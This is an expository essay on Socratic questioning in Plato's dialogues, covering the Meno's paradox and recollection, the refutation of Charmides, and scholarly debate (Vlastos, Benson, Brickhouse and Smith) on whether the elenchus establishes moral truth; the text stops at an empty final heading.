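# Socratic questioning and recollection as models of recognizing moral truth

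## What are the elenchus, Meno's paradox and recollection?

Socratic questioning is a way of examining people's beliefs by asking them questions and drawing consequences from their answers. It is named after Socrates, an Athenian philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who mostly asked people about ethical questions such as what courage is, what justice is, and whether anyone can learn to be good. Scholars call his cross-examination the elenchus, from a Greek word for a test or a refutation. His younger follower Plato wrote the conversations that made it famous. In one of them, the *Meno*, Socrates faces Meno's paradox, an argument that nobody can learn anything by inquiry. He answers it with the doctrine of recollection, according to which what we call learning is the soul's recovery of something it already has.

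These ideas raise two questions. Does such questioning ever produce moral knowledge, or does it only show people that they lack it? Can people recognize a moral truth that they could not have found alone?

### Socrates, Plato and the dialogues

Socrates lived from 469 to 399 BCE and wrote nothing. He talked in the marketplace with almost anyone who would join him, took no money for it and denied that he was a teacher. When he was about seventy, an Athenian court convicted him of irreverence toward the gods and of corrupting the young, and the city executed him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* explains, all information about him is second-hand, and the witnesses disagree. The comic playwright Aristophanes put him on stage in 423 BCE as a teacher of slick argument who helps people dodge their debts. The soldier and historian Xenophon portrayed him as a practical adviser.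 Plato, who was about twenty-five at the time of the trial, made Socrates the main speaker in most of his dialogues and never gave himself a speaking part.

The Socratic problem is the difficulty of recovering the historical Socrates from these portraits. Some writers use "Socrates" for the historical person and hold that certain early dialogues pursue his questions as he did. Others, according to *Vlastos and Socrates* (2020), do not assume this and use the name only for the character in Plato's early dialogues. From here on, "Socrates" means Plato's character, in the *Meno* as well as the early works, because whether a method of questioning can reach moral truth does not depend on who first used it.

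Readers usually sort Plato's dialogues into early, middle and late. In the early ones, such as the *Euthyphro* on piety and the *Laches* on courage, Socrates refutes one definition after another and the conversation ends without an answer. In middle dialogues such as the *Phaedo* and most of the *Republic*, he argues for large positive theories, including the immortality of the soul and the existence of Forms, which are unchanging standards like Justice itself or Beauty itself. The evidence is firmest for the late group, because the *Laws* and five other works share habits of style that set them apart from the rest of Plato's work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato (427—347 B.C.E.)* places the *Meno* between the early and middle groups, at about 387 to 380 BCE.

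The order of the dialogues outside the late group is much less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Plato leaves open the possibility that he wrote puzzling introductory works and ambitious theoretical ones side by side for much of his life. The *Theaetetus* is not a beginner's work, but its search for a definition of knowledge still fails. In 1997, John Cooper objected to sorting the dialogues into early and middle ones for new readers because "no such order is objectively known".

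The dispute matters because Gregory Vlastos, the most influential modern interpreter of Socrates, based his account of Plato's development on the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues. He held that Plato began by believing in his teacher's method, grew dissatisfied with his teacher's views and then developed his own philosophy. On that account, it is natural to read recollection as Plato's own remedy for something missing in Socratic refutation. Anyone who doubts the chronology has less reason to accept that reading, but can still examine what Socrates does in a conversation without knowing when Plato wrote it.

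References to Plato use the page numbers of an edition published in 1578 by the French printer Henri Estienne, whose Latin name was Stephanus. Each page is split into five sections, a to e. Editors still print his numbers in the margin so that readers of different translations can find the same passage. "*Meno* 80d" means section d of page 80, and the *Meno* opens at 70a because it starts on page 70 of its volume.

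### How the elenchus works

Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, describes a common form behind the many conversations. Socrates asks a question that will bring out the wisdom someone claims or is reputed to have, often a question like "What is courage?" The person who answers is the respondent, and the answer is the thesis, p. Socrates then asks further questions, and the respondent grants further statements, the premises q, r and so on. Finally Socrates shows that the premises together entail not-p. An example from *Meno* 73c–d, slightly simplified, fits in two lines:

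- Thesis: virtue is the ability to rule over people (p).
- Premises: a slave can have virtue (q), but a slave does not rule (r).

Meno has agreed that someone who rules is no longer a slave, so he cannot also hold both that virtue is simply the ability to rule and that a slave can be virtuous. John Cooper, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), cautions that a contradiction alone does not show which of the statements is false.

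For Socrates, the contradiction shows that the respondent lacks the knowledge he claimed. Dutilh Novaes (2022), in *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation*, therefore treats the elenchus as a test of whether a person's beliefs are consistent. In her view, Socrates primarily refutes a person, whereas modern philosophers who look for counterexamples try to refute a claim or definition.

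Aporia is the state of puzzlement in which a respondent no longer knows what to say. It differs from the contradiction that causes it, because people can contradict themselves without feeling puzzled. It also differs from admitting ignorance. Euthyphro and Laches both find that they cannot say what they think they know, yet neither admits that he does not know it. Scholars also call a whole dialogue "aporetic" when it ends without an answer, as the *Theaetetus* does after Socrates and a gifted young mathematician reject three definitions of knowledge.

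The elenchus often fails even to make people accept their own ignorance. Benson counted 34 respondents in the Socratic dialogues, of whom 21 have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None of the 21 proves to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant. The examination stops there for five of the seven and continues only for Meno and his slave. This is one reason the *Meno* is the natural place to look for something beyond refutation.

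### What happens in the *Meno*

Plato set the conversation in Athens in 402 BCE, three years before Socrates' trial. Meno is a rich and confident visitor from Thessaly in northern Greece, about twenty years old. His host is Anytus, a politician who will later help prosecute Socrates. Glenn Rawson's *Plato: Meno*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the conversation in three stages.

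Meno opens the dialogue abruptly by asking whether virtue comes by teaching, by practice, by nature or in some other way (70a). The Greek word, *aretê*, also means excellence, so a fast horse or a sharp knife can have it. In a human being, it is roughly whatever makes that person good or admirable. Socrates replies that he cannot tell how people get virtue when he does not know what it is, just as someone with no idea who Meno is could not tell whether Meno is rich.

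Meno thinks virtue is easy to define. A man's virtue is to manage the city's affairs, help his friends and harm his enemies; a woman's is to run the house well and obey her husband; children, old men and slaves have others. Socrates says he asked for one virtue and received a swarm. Bees differ in size and beauty but not in being bees, and he wants to know what all virtues likewise have in common (72a–c). Meno next proposes the ability to rule, which fails for the reason given above and also because ruling unjustly is not a virtue. Finally, he proposes the desire for fine things together with the power to get them. But getting gold is a virtue only if one gets it justly, and justice is a part of virtue, so Meno is defining virtue in terms of one of its own parts (79a–e).

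By this point Meno is in aporia, at a loss for an answer. He compares Socrates to a stingray that numbs whatever touches it. He then objects to the inquiry itself, asking how anyone can search for something without knowing at all what it is, or recognize it if they find it (80d).

Socrates replies to the paradox with a doctrine he credits to priests and poets, that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so that learning is recollection (81a–e). To demonstrate this, he asks one of Meno's slaves, who has never been taught geometry, how to draw a square with twice the area of a given square. The slave goes wrong twice, admits that he does not know, and finally agrees to the correct construction. In Socrates' view, the slave now has true opinion, a correct belief without the explanation that would make it knowledge. To gain knowledge, he would need to go through such questions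 many times and in many ways (85c–d). Socrates does not vouch for the details of the doctrine, but he would fight for the practical lesson that people who believe they ought to search for what they do not know will be better, braver and less lazy (86b–c).

Socrates wants to resume the search for a definition, but Meno prefers his original question. In the third stage Socrates agrees to take it up, on condition that they argue from hypotheses, as mathematicians do. His hypothesis is that people can teach virtue if, and only if, it is a kind of knowledge. He argues that virtue is always good, while wealth, strength and even courage do harm when used foolishly. Only knowledge is good in every case, so virtue must be some kind of knowledge and there should be teachers of it (87b–89a). Socrates then looks for these teachers and finds none. Anytus despises the sophists, travelling teachers who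 charged fees for lessons in virtue and public speaking. He trusts any decent Athenian gentleman to teach virtue, but he cannot explain why the city's most admired statesmen failed to make their own sons good, and he withdraws after warning Socrates to be careful what he says. Socrates now argues that if there are no teachers of virtue, nobody can teach it and it is not knowledge.

Socrates' solution is true opinion. A traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will arrive just as surely as one who knows the road (97a–b). But true opinions tend to run away until someone ties them down by working out the reason, and Socrates identifies this tying down with recollection (98a). He then suggests that good people may act well by true opinion, which comes to them as a kind of divine gift. He ends by repeating that he and Meno will not really know how people acquire virtue until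 they have found out what it is.

That ending is not a reliable guide to Plato's settled view of moral education. It rests on the hypothesis that people teach only knowledge, and Rawson points out that this is hard to reconcile with the geometry lesson, whose main point was that learners must work out knowledge for themselves. He suspects that the hypothesis is really Meno's, since Meno wants to hear the answer and keeps declining to look for it. This is plausible, though Socrates never says so. Either way, the *Meno* contains a successful inquiry in geometry and an unfinished one about virtue.

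### Finding an answer and checking one

Meno's objection at 80d conflates the difficulty of looking for an answer with the difficulty of recognizing it. These call for different abilities. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers greater than one multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Even if a helper supplies the numbers, the person who then multiplies them still verifies the answer for themselves.

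A questioner can be a helper of this kind. Socrates suggests possibilities that people would not have thought of, and in the geometry lesson he himself introduces the line that solves the problem. The slave did not find the line, so the question is whether he could check it. The same holds when a questioner suggests to someone that it is wrong to harm even an enemy. Recognition occurs if the respondent comes to see for herself that the claim is true and why. Her answer would sound the same to a listener if it were guided agreement, in which she says yes because the questions were heading that way and does not grasp the reasons.

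The two opening questions can therefore have different answers. Perhaps the elenchus yields only refutations, but people can recognize a moral truth when someone else states it. Or perhaps skilful questions lead people to true moral conclusions that they merely accept, and so hold as true opinion at best. Checking is also harder to describe in ethics than in arithmetic. The traveller to Larissa finds out on arrival whether the directions were good, but it is not obvious what would count as arriving at the right account of courage.

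### What "moral truth" commits one to

People who speak of moral truths hold that some claims about how to live or what is right are true, and that a person or a whole city can be mistaken about them. Socrates assumes this in the *Gorgias* when he calls a false belief about justice and the good life the greatest evil a person can have (458a–b). The assumption does not require belief in Forms, an immortal soul or rules without exceptions. Many self-described moral realists add that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels, but other philosophers explain moral truth by what people would agree to under good conditions.

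Some philosophers deny that there are any moral truths. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to describe moral facts and always fail, because there are none. Expressivists, in the classic version of their view, hold that someone who says "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude and does not describe anything. Neither group can ask whether questioning leads people to moral truth in the sense Socrates had in mind, but both can ask whether it improves moral views by another standard, such as whether people end up better informed about the facts of a case, or hold views that survive further reflection and do not change with the next questioner. Consistency is the standard closest to what the elenchus tests, but it is weak on its own, since Meno could have removed his contradiction by keeping his definition and denying that slaves can be virtuous.

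## What does a Socratic refutation prove?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias tells Socrates that his young cousin Charmides is exceptionally temperate. "Temperance" translates *sôphrosynê*, the virtue of a sensible and self-controlled person. Socrates reasons that anyone who has this virtue must have some opinion about what it is (159a), so he asks Charmides for his.

### Charmides' first definition

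Charmides hesitates before he answers. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. Charmides says that temperance is doing everything in an orderly and quiet way, such as walking in the street or talking. In a word, it is quietness (159b).
2. Socrates asks whether temperance is one of the fine things, and Charmides says that it is (159c). The Greek word for "fine", *kalos*, also means noble, honourable or beautiful.
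3. Socrates turns to physical activities. Is it finer to write the same letters quickly or quietly? Quickly, says Charmides, and he gives the same answer for reading, playing the lyre, wrestling, boxing, running and jumping (159c–d).
4. The same turns out to hold for the mind. Charmides agrees that it is finer to learn, teach, remember, understand and deliberate quickly than to do so quietly and slowly (159e–160b).
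5. Socrates concludes that temperance is not quietness, since temperance is fine (160b).
6. He adds a fallback. Even if quiet actions were fine just as often as quick ones, temperance would be no more a matter of acting quietly than of acting quickly (160c–d).

Charmides accepts this, and Socrates tells him to look into himself again and try another definition. Without its examples, the argument needs only three statements:

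- p: temperance is quietness.
- q: temperance is always fine.
- r: quietness is not always fine.

If temperance is quietness, whatever is true of one is true of the other. So p and q together imply that quietness is always fine, which contradicts r. This version is slightly tidier than the conversation, where Charmides agrees only that temperance is among the fine things, not that it is always fine. Socrates needs the stronger claim, because if temperance were fine only on some occasions, it could still be quietness.

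### Vlastos's five steps

Gregory Vlastos thought that Socrates' refutations followed a standard pattern. His article "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983) set off the modern debate about what they prove. *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of that debate, gives his pattern in five steps:

1. The respondent asserts a thesis, p, which Socrates thinks false and wants to refute.
2. Socrates gets the respondent to agree to further premises, q, r and so on.
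3. Socrates argues from these premises and does not argue for them.
4. Socrates shows, and the respondent agrees, that the premises entail not-p.
5. Socrates claims that he has proved not-p true and p false.

Vlastos drew his main evidence for the last step from the *Gorgias*. There Socrates argues against Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, that doing injustice is worse than suffering it, and then asks whether he has not proved that what he said was true (479e). In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Cooper finds a similar confidence in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods, then accepts ideas that contradict this definition. Socrates treats the definition as false and asks for a new one (10d–11a). He does not usually seem to consider that the other ideas might be the faulty ones.

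### The gap in the argument

Logic supports Vlastos's first four steps but not the fifth, because a contradiction alone does not show which statement is false. Any two of p, q and r imply that the third is false. Socrates used q and r against p, but Charmides could have argued just as validly from p and q that quietness is always fine, or from p and r that temperance is sometimes not fine. Socrates would have proved p false if he had derived a contradiction from it alone, but he also relied on q and r, so the false statement may be one of those instead.

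Charmides therefore had several ways to restore consistency:

- He could give up p, as he did.
- He could give up q and say that temperance is not always fine. Perhaps it suits most occasions but is out of place in a wrestling match.
- He could give up r and say that quietness is always fine. He would then have to take back his answers about writing and wrestling, or explain that speed makes someone a better wrestler without making him a finer person.
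- He could say that Socrates had misunderstood him. Socrates first contrasts "quickly" with "quietly", then with "slowly", and then with "quietly and slowly", as if these were the same. But a boy can write both fast and quietly. If Charmides meant a calm and orderly manner, examples of slowness do not count against him.

The last reply is the best, because it lets Charmides keep everything he believes about temperance and wrestling. It also shows that a respondent can lose an argument through inexperience. Charmides is young, he is talking to a famous questioner in front of a crowd, and he does not notice that the wording has changed.

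Socrates refutes Charmides' next definition, that temperance is modesty, on even weaker grounds. He quotes Homer's line that modesty is no good companion for a man in need, and Charmides agrees, though he could have said that Homer was wrong. It follows that modesty is sometimes not good, so it cannot be temperance, which is always good (160e–161b).

Vlastos called this difficulty the problem of the elenchus. How can Socrates claim to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he gave no reason for in that argument? Vlastos described such premises as "logically unsecured within the argument". That is slightly too strong for the quietness argument, where about a dozen examples support r. But Charmides simply assents to each example, and nobody offers any support for q.

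As Benson points out, anyone who wants to refute an opponent has to find premises and derive the negation of the opponent's claim from them. Mathematicians and lawyers do this too, so the form of the argument is not the source of the problem. Whether a refutation succeeds depends on whether its premises are more credible than the claim under attack. The problem of the elenchus is therefore why anyone should trust the premises, q and r, more than the claim, p.

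### The rule that respondents must say what they believe

Socrates does make one demand, that people answer him sincerely. In Plato's *Crito*, when he asks his old friend Crito whether it is ever right to return a wrong for a wrong, he warns him not to agree to anything he does not believe, because few people think it is never right (49d). In the *Republic*, he asks Thrasymachus, a combative teacher of rhetoric, not to answer against his real opinion (346a). In the *Gorgias*, he begs Callicles, an ambitious young politician, in the name of friendship not to joke or give random answers that go against his convictions (500b).

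Without this rule, a refutation could expose a conflict between sentences without finding anything wrong with the answerer's beliefs. That would have happened if Charmides had only been playing along when he agreed that temperance is fine. Socrates also wants to examine how people live. He tells Callicles that they are discussing which kind of life is best (500c), and only sincere answers can reveal how Callicles thinks he should live. Embarrassment, like joking, can keep people from answering sincerely. Socrates remarks that it led Polus and his teacher Gorgias to contradict themselves in front of a large audience (487b).

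This kind of rule suits an examination better than a contest. Aristotle later described formal debates between a questioner and an answerer, and Dutilh Novaes explains that the answerer's only task was to avoid refutation for a fixed time.

Socrates does not always enforce the rule that the person he questions must say what he believes. When Callicles says, only to stay consistent, that pleasure and the good are the same, Socrates objects that Callicles is no longer a fit partner in the search for truth (495a). Later, when Callicles is losing, he says he has been making concessions in jest (499b). Socrates complains but makes do with what Callicles will give him. Callicles then agrees only to finish the argument and please Gorgias (501c), and eventually refuses to go on (505c–d). Socrates ends up answering his own questions, and he invites everyone present to refute him if he grants himself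 anything untrue (505e–506a).

Two other dialogues contain apparent exceptions. Thrasymachus claims that injustice is a virtue, and asks what difference it makes whether he believes this. Socrates says that it makes none (*Republic* 349a–b). In the *Protagoras*, Socrates examines claims that most people accept, although the sophist Protagoras says that he does not accept them (333c, 352c–d).

Benson defends the rule against both. Thrasymachus' claim is the thesis, not one of the premises. The rule requires sincerity about the premises, and Thrasymachus admits to believing the statements from which Socrates is about to derive the opposite, that justice is a virtue. Benson suggests that Protagoras knows he is committed to the claims and is only ashamed to say so. The explanation of Thrasymachus fits the text well, but the one about Protagoras is weaker because it requires Socrates to know better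 than Protagoras what Protagoras believes.

The end of the conversation with Callicles is harder to bring under the rule, because Socrates answers his own questions there and so cannot expose a conflict in someone else's beliefs. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, Benson treats the part of the *Gorgias* after Callicles' refutation as a different kind of argument. This is reasonable, but it means that Socrates sometimes wants to know whether a claim is true, whoever holds it. When Charmides offers a third definition that he has picked up from someone else, Socrates says they need to consider whether it is true, not who said it (161c).

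### Benson's non-constructive argument

On a constructive reading, the elenchus can establish that a thesis is false. Benson argued in 1987 that it cannot, because Socrates places two constraints on it. Under the sincerity rule, which Benson calls the doxastic constraint, the respondent must believe the thesis and every premise. Under the availability constraint, the respondent must also be able to follow the argument and see that it works. Socrates wants to convince people of their ignorance, as a first step toward knowledge, and an argument they cannot follow will not convince them.

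Suppose that Charmides meets both constraints. He believes that temperance is quietness, that temperance is always fine and that quietness is not always fine. He follows the reasoning and sees that these beliefs conflict. But his only reason for accepting any of them is that he believes it, and this reason supports all three equally. He learns that at least one is false, but not which. On this non-constructive reading, the elenchus exposes inconsistency and therefore ignorance.

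Benson later restated the argument in four steps:

1. The only thing Socrates requires of a premise is that the respondent believes it.
2. He requires the same of the thesis.
3. So he recognizes no difference in credibility between the premises and the thesis.
4. So he does not take himself to have shown that the thesis is false.

Most of the dispute concerns the first step, for which Benson has three kinds of evidence. First, when Socrates comments on whether to accept a premise, he appeals only to what the respondent believes. In the *Laches*, for instance, he asks whether a man who dives into a well without skill is braver than an expert who does the same, and he lets the answer depend on what the general Laches thinks (193c). Second, Benson finds that the only feature all the premises share is that the respondent believes them. Some are not self-evident, some go against common opinion,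 and some are not Socrates' own beliefs. Third, Socrates claims to examine anyone he meets, young or old, citizen or stranger, and belief is the only qualification he can expect all of them to have.

Benson has to refine this because of a passage about Polus. Socrates tells Polus that he already believes doing injustice to be worse than suffering it, although Polus flatly denies it (*Gorgias* 474b). Socrates seems to mean that this follows from other things Polus believes. If people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, Socrates could have used the claim as a premise at once, without the long argument that comes next. Benson therefore adds that respondents must recognize that they believe a premise before Socrates can use it.

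The weakest step in the argument is from the fact that someone holds several beliefs to the conclusion that those beliefs are equally credible. Benson accepts that people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Charmides has probably taken it for granted all his life that temperance is fine, but he defined it as quietness only a moment ago, because someone asked him for a definition. Dropping the newer idea seems sensible. Benson answers that Socrates never treats the strength of a belief as evidence for it. That is a good reason to doubt that Socrates relied on it, and people do hold many prejudices firmly, but neither point shows that Charmides was wrong to revise his beliefs as he did.

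Benson also admits that his first two steps do not quite establish the fourth. They show that Socrates has not proved the thesis false, but Socrates might not have noticed this. His words to Charmides support both readings. He says that temperance cannot be quietness "by this argument at least", and he reminds Charmides that they had assumed temperance to be a fine thing (160b–d). Both remarks suggest he knows that his conclusion depends on his premises. Yet he never invites Charmides to reconsider those premises, and immediately asks for a new definition.

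### Why a contradiction refutes a claim to knowledge

On Benson's reading, a contradiction is still enough to show that the respondent lacks the knowledge he claimed. This requires only one further assumption, that people who know what temperance is have consistent beliefs about it. A mountain guide might say that the path starts south of the river, that the hut lies north of it, and that the path reaches the hut without crossing the river. Hikers who have never seen the valley can tell that this guide does not know the way without finding out which statement is false.

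This also explains how Socrates can refute people about virtue while denying that he knows what virtue is. He only needs to see that their answers conflict.

The assumption would be too strong for everyday knowledge. A woman can know that her brother was born in March and still have muddled beliefs about how old he is. Benson replies that Socrates has something more demanding in mind, closer to wisdom or expertise. People who claim to be experts on temperance, and would advise others on how to live, should be able to answer a few questions about it without contradicting themselves.

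A reviewer of Benson's *Socratic Wisdom* finds the book's minimal view of the elenchus compelling and infers from it that Charmides may be ignorant of temperance and yet accept a definition that turns out to be true. Understanding covers a whole field of connected statements, so someone can lack it and still accept a true statement within the field. If a wiser defender could explain away the examples about writing and wrestling, the definition of temperance as quietness would survive, and Socrates would still have been right that Charmides did not know what temperance is.

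### A weaker and a stronger result

A refutation may prove only that the respondent's beliefs conflict, and hence that he lacks knowledge, or it may prove the stronger result that his thesis is false. *Socratic Philosophizing* reports a similar distinction that Don Adams drew in 1998 between "hypothetical" and "categorical" interpretations. On the hypothetical interpretation, Socrates concludes only that if temperance is always fine and quietness is not, then temperance is not quietness. On the categorical interpretation, he concludes outright that temperance is not quietness.

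Scholars disagree in the same way about Aristotle. *The Aristotelian elenchus* explains that if refutation yields only the weaker result, it cannot establish any specific conclusion, positive or negative. If it yields the stronger one, philosophers can build on the conclusion and whatever follows from it. According to Dutilh Novaes, Aristotle's questioner picks one thesis at the start and tries to make the answerer contradict it, whereas Socrates does not single out any of a person's commitments as the faulty one.

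If a refutation could prove a thesis false, how much moral truth it established would depend on the thesis. Learning that temperance is not quietness tells us very little, because countless other definitions remain. But if it is false that returning a wrong for a wrong is sometimes right, then doing so is never right. Socrates argues from this principle in the *Crito* that he must stay in prison and die. Proving the thesis false would establish a moral truth that most people reject. Socrates would first need some reason to trust his premises more than the thesis, and Vlastos thought that the *Gorgias* supplied one.

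## Did Socrates' questioning ever establish a positive moral truth?

The best candidate is an argument in the *Gorgias* that doing injustice is worse than suffering it. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, finds this absurd and offers Archelaus as a counterexample. Archelaus became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and the rightful heir, a boy of about seven (471a–c). Nobody punished him, and Polus thinks he is obviously happy. Socrates holds that any unjust man is wretched, and more wretched if he goes unpunished. When Polus laughs and tells him to ask anyone present, Socrates replies that the only witness he needs is Polus (474a).

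### The argument against Polus

Polus distinguishes what is bad from what is shameful. The Greek word for "shameful", *aischron*, also means ugly, and it is the opposite of *kalon*, "fine". W. R. M. Lamb's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1925) has "foul" and "fair". Polus says that suffering injustice is worse than doing it, but that doing it is more shameful (474c). Socrates tries to show that he cannot hold both views. In Plato's text the argument runs as follows:

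1. People call bodies, colours, sounds, laws and studies fine because they are beneficial, pleasant or both. A fine body, for instance, is useful for some purpose or delights those who look at it (474d–475a).
2. Shameful things are the opposite, so they are shameful because they are painful, bad or both (475a).
3. So if one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, worse or both (475a–b).
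4. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it (475b).
5. So doing injustice is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both (475b).
6. People who do injustice are not in more pain than people who suffer it (475c).
7. So doing injustice is not more painful, and cannot be both more painful and worse (475c).
8. So doing injustice is worse (475c).

Socrates adds that nobody would choose the worse and more shameful of two things, and Polus agrees (475d–e).

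Roberts, in *Callicles’ Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato’s Gorgias*, identifies steps 3 (the general rule), 4 and 6 as the crucial premises. If they are true and their words keep the same meaning, the conclusion follows, and it would also tell people which of two evils to choose. Socrates had said earlier that he would want neither, but would rather suffer injustice than do it (469c).

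### Painful to whom?

Vlastos argued in "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967), sixteen years before he posed the problem of the elenchus, that Socrates' argument against Polus fails. His objection, as *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) explains, concerns who feels the pleasure or pain. In step 1, fine things please the people who see or hear them. By the same standard, shameful things are painful to the people who see, hear or think about them. But in step 6 Socrates asks whether wrongdoers feel more pain than their victims, when he should have asked whether doing wrong or suffering it is more painful to contemplate.

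Polus would have had a good answer to that question. Vlastos suggests that most people feel resentment more readily and more strongly than pity, so a prospering villain pains them more than a suffering innocent. Athenians who heard about Archelaus might have pitied the drowned boy but been more upset that his murderer was on the throne. Doing injustice would then be more shameful than suffering it because it is more painful to think about, but that would not show which is worse. Vlastos called Socrates' victory hollow and thought Plato himself had misjudged it.

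According to Roberts, other commentators have replied that the argument is valid once its ambiguities are removed. It can be made valid, but each way of doing so leaves a premise without support. If "painful" means painful to onlookers throughout, Polus has no reason to grant step 6. If it means painful to the person who does or suffers the thing, step 6 is supported, but the examples of colours and sounds no longer support step 3, because they concern only the pleasure of those who look and listen. If it means painful to anyone at all, step 6 has to include the pain of onlookers, and Polus again has no reason to grant it.

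The word "worse" raises a similar problem. Laws are fine partly because they benefit a city, so a murder might be shameful because it harms the city or the victim. Socrates needs the murder to be worse for the murderer, because otherwise Polus could agree that murder is the worse thing to happen and still prefer to be the murderer.

*The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) defends Socrates' argument against Polus as incomplete rather than fallacious. One of its main premises needs more support, which Socrates gives in his later conversation with Callicles and in the story about the afterlife that ends the dialogue. On this view, the exchange with Polus does not establish the conclusion on its own, and the whole dialogue does so only for readers who accept that further support. Carpenter and Polansky proposed in 2002 that the fallacy is deliberate. By arguing unfairly,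 Socrates does Polus an injustice, and so acts out what they are discussing. This reading is hard to reconcile with how seriously Socrates takes the conclusion afterwards.

### Callicles' objection

Callicles objects that Polus granted step 4 only because he was ashamed to say what he thought (482d–e). He argues that doing injustice is more shameful by convention, but that weak people made the conventions to restrain the strong. By nature, whatever is worse is more shameful, and suffering injustice is worse (483a–c). If step 3 is about what is shameful by nature and step 4 about what is shameful by convention, step 5 does not follow. Roberts doubts that Polus had this distinction in mind, since Callicles introduces it, but anyone who shares Callicles' view can accept every premise and reject the conclusion.

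Socrates answers Callicles' claim directly only once. He argues that the many are stronger than any one man, so their conventions are those of the naturally superior (488d–489b). Callicles replies that he did not mean superior in brute strength. Injustice then drops out of the discussion for about sixteen pages of the standard numbering, while Socrates argues that a temperate life is happier than one of unlimited appetite.

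Roberts reads these pages as an indirect reply. Callicles thinks it is good to take more than one's share because he thinks the best life means having huge appetites and satisfying them. If he is wrong about the best life, he loses his reason for rejecting the argument against Polus. This would explain why Socrates says at 508b–c that his earlier claims now stand. But removing Callicles' reason for rejecting a premise does not give anyone else a reason to accept it. And nothing Socrates says about temperance settles whose pain counts in step 6.

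### Iron and adamant

Socrates has few doubts. After the first argument he tells Polus that what he himself had said was true (475e). He then argues that wrongdoers are better off if they are punished. Just punishment is fine, he reasons, so it must be pleasant or beneficial. Nobody enjoys being punished, so it must be beneficial, and it benefits wrongdoers by relieving the soul of injustice as medicine relieves the body of disease (476a–479a). Vlastos's question applies here too, because the punishment of a tyrant may be very pleasant for those who watch it. Socrates waits until after this second argument to ask whether he has not proved his statement true (479e). The supposed proof therefore covers two claims, that wrongdoers are always more wretched than their victims and that unpunished wrongdoers are more wretched than punished ones.

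Socrates is bolder still with Callicles, telling him that unless he can refute these claims, he will be in discord with himself all his life (482b). Later, Plato has Socrates say that reasons of iron and adamant, a legendary unbreakable material, hold his view in place. But Socrates adds "so it would seem", and says he does not know how these things are, only that nobody he has met has been able to say otherwise without becoming ridiculous (508e–509a). Shortly before, he had said that he was not speaking as someone who knows but was searching along with the others (506a).

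Vlastos distinguished two kinds of knowledge to explain how Socrates could both deny and claim moral knowledge. According to Wolfsdorf's *Socrates, Vlastos, and Analytic Philosophy* (2019), Vlastos's Socrates denies having certain and infallible moral knowledge but claims a fallible kind, made up of beliefs that have so far survived the elenchus. Wolfsdorf doubts that a fallible state can count as knowledge at all and reports that most analytic scholars of the early dialogues reject the distinction.

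Adams's simpler explanation from 1998, which *Socratic Philosophizing* summarizes, is that Socrates believes whatever the evidence favours and stays ready to change his mind. In the *Crito* he says that he has always followed the argument that seems best to him on reflection (46b). Someone who reasons this way can act firmly on a conclusion, even die for it, without claiming to know it.

### Vlastos's solution

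Socrates' firmness still needs a justification, because the evidence in an elenchus consists of premises that nobody has argued for. Vlastos tried to supply one in 1983. He proposed that in the *Gorgias* Socrates relies on two assumptions, A and B, and on a conclusion he draws from them, C:

- A: Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- B: Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent.
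- C: Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

A would explain why Socrates is so sure of his one witness. If Polus had taken back step 4, Socrates would have expected to find other beliefs Polus held that led to the same conclusion. If C holds, the premises are true because Socrates accepts them himself, and whatever follows from them is also true.

C is supposed to follow from A and B. If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by A he would also have true beliefs that entail its negation. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, but by B they are consistent. So he has no false moral beliefs.

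In 1984 Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith found a gap in this proof. B covers only Socrates' moral beliefs, while the true beliefs in A need not be moral ones. Suppose a man believes three things:

- It is right to return this knife to its owner today.
- It is never right to give a knife to someone who will commit murder with it.
- The owner will commit murder with this knife today.

The first belief is false, and the other two are true and entail its negation, as A requires. But the third belief is factual, and without it the two moral beliefs do not contradict each other. The man's moral beliefs are therefore consistent, as B requires, even though one of them is false.

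One possible repair is to strengthen A so that a person's true moral beliefs are always enough to expose a false one. But Socrates often needs factual premises, such as step 6 against Polus. Another repair is to strengthen B so that it also covers the factual beliefs Socrates uses in refutations. C would then follow, provided these include all the factual beliefs that matter. Brickhouse and Smith saw no evidence that Socrates assumed this. His remark that philosophy always holds the same views (482a) doesn't show that he did, since people can repeat the same views all their lives without noticing that they conflict. Polansky thought this objection too strict, since Socrates could point out that the facts he uses have never yet clashed with his moral beliefs.

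### Can experience support A?

Even if the proof worked, Socrates would need a reason to believe A. Vlastos answered that A had proved true in Socrates' experience. But in a conversation Socrates can observe only that someone's beliefs conflict. To count the conversation as a case of A, he must already know that the thesis was false and the premises true, and he cannot learn that from the elenchus. Richard Kraut made this objection, as did Brickhouse and Smith, and it is decisive. Socrates' experience supports only the weaker claim that people who disagree with him also hold beliefs that favour his side. That is evidence for A only if his side is right, which A was meant to help show.

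Kraut, whose reply appeared in the same volume as Vlastos's article, also thought A astonishingly overconfident. If Polus kept withdrawing premises and asking Socrates to start again, Socrates would eventually run out of arguments. Kraut rejected B as well. He took Socrates' frequent confessions of perplexity to be sincere, which suggests that Socrates' moral beliefs are not entirely consistent.

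In his answer to Kraut, Vlastos admitted that there is no evidence for A outside the *Gorgias*. He now said that in earlier dialogues Socrates argues much as other philosophers do, from premises so reasonable and so firmly rooted in people's beliefs that he does not expect anyone to take them back. In his account, Plato added A as a "gift" to his teacher, soon saw that experience could not justify it, and later turned to recollection for a new defence of the method.

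### Do the premises need a guarantee?

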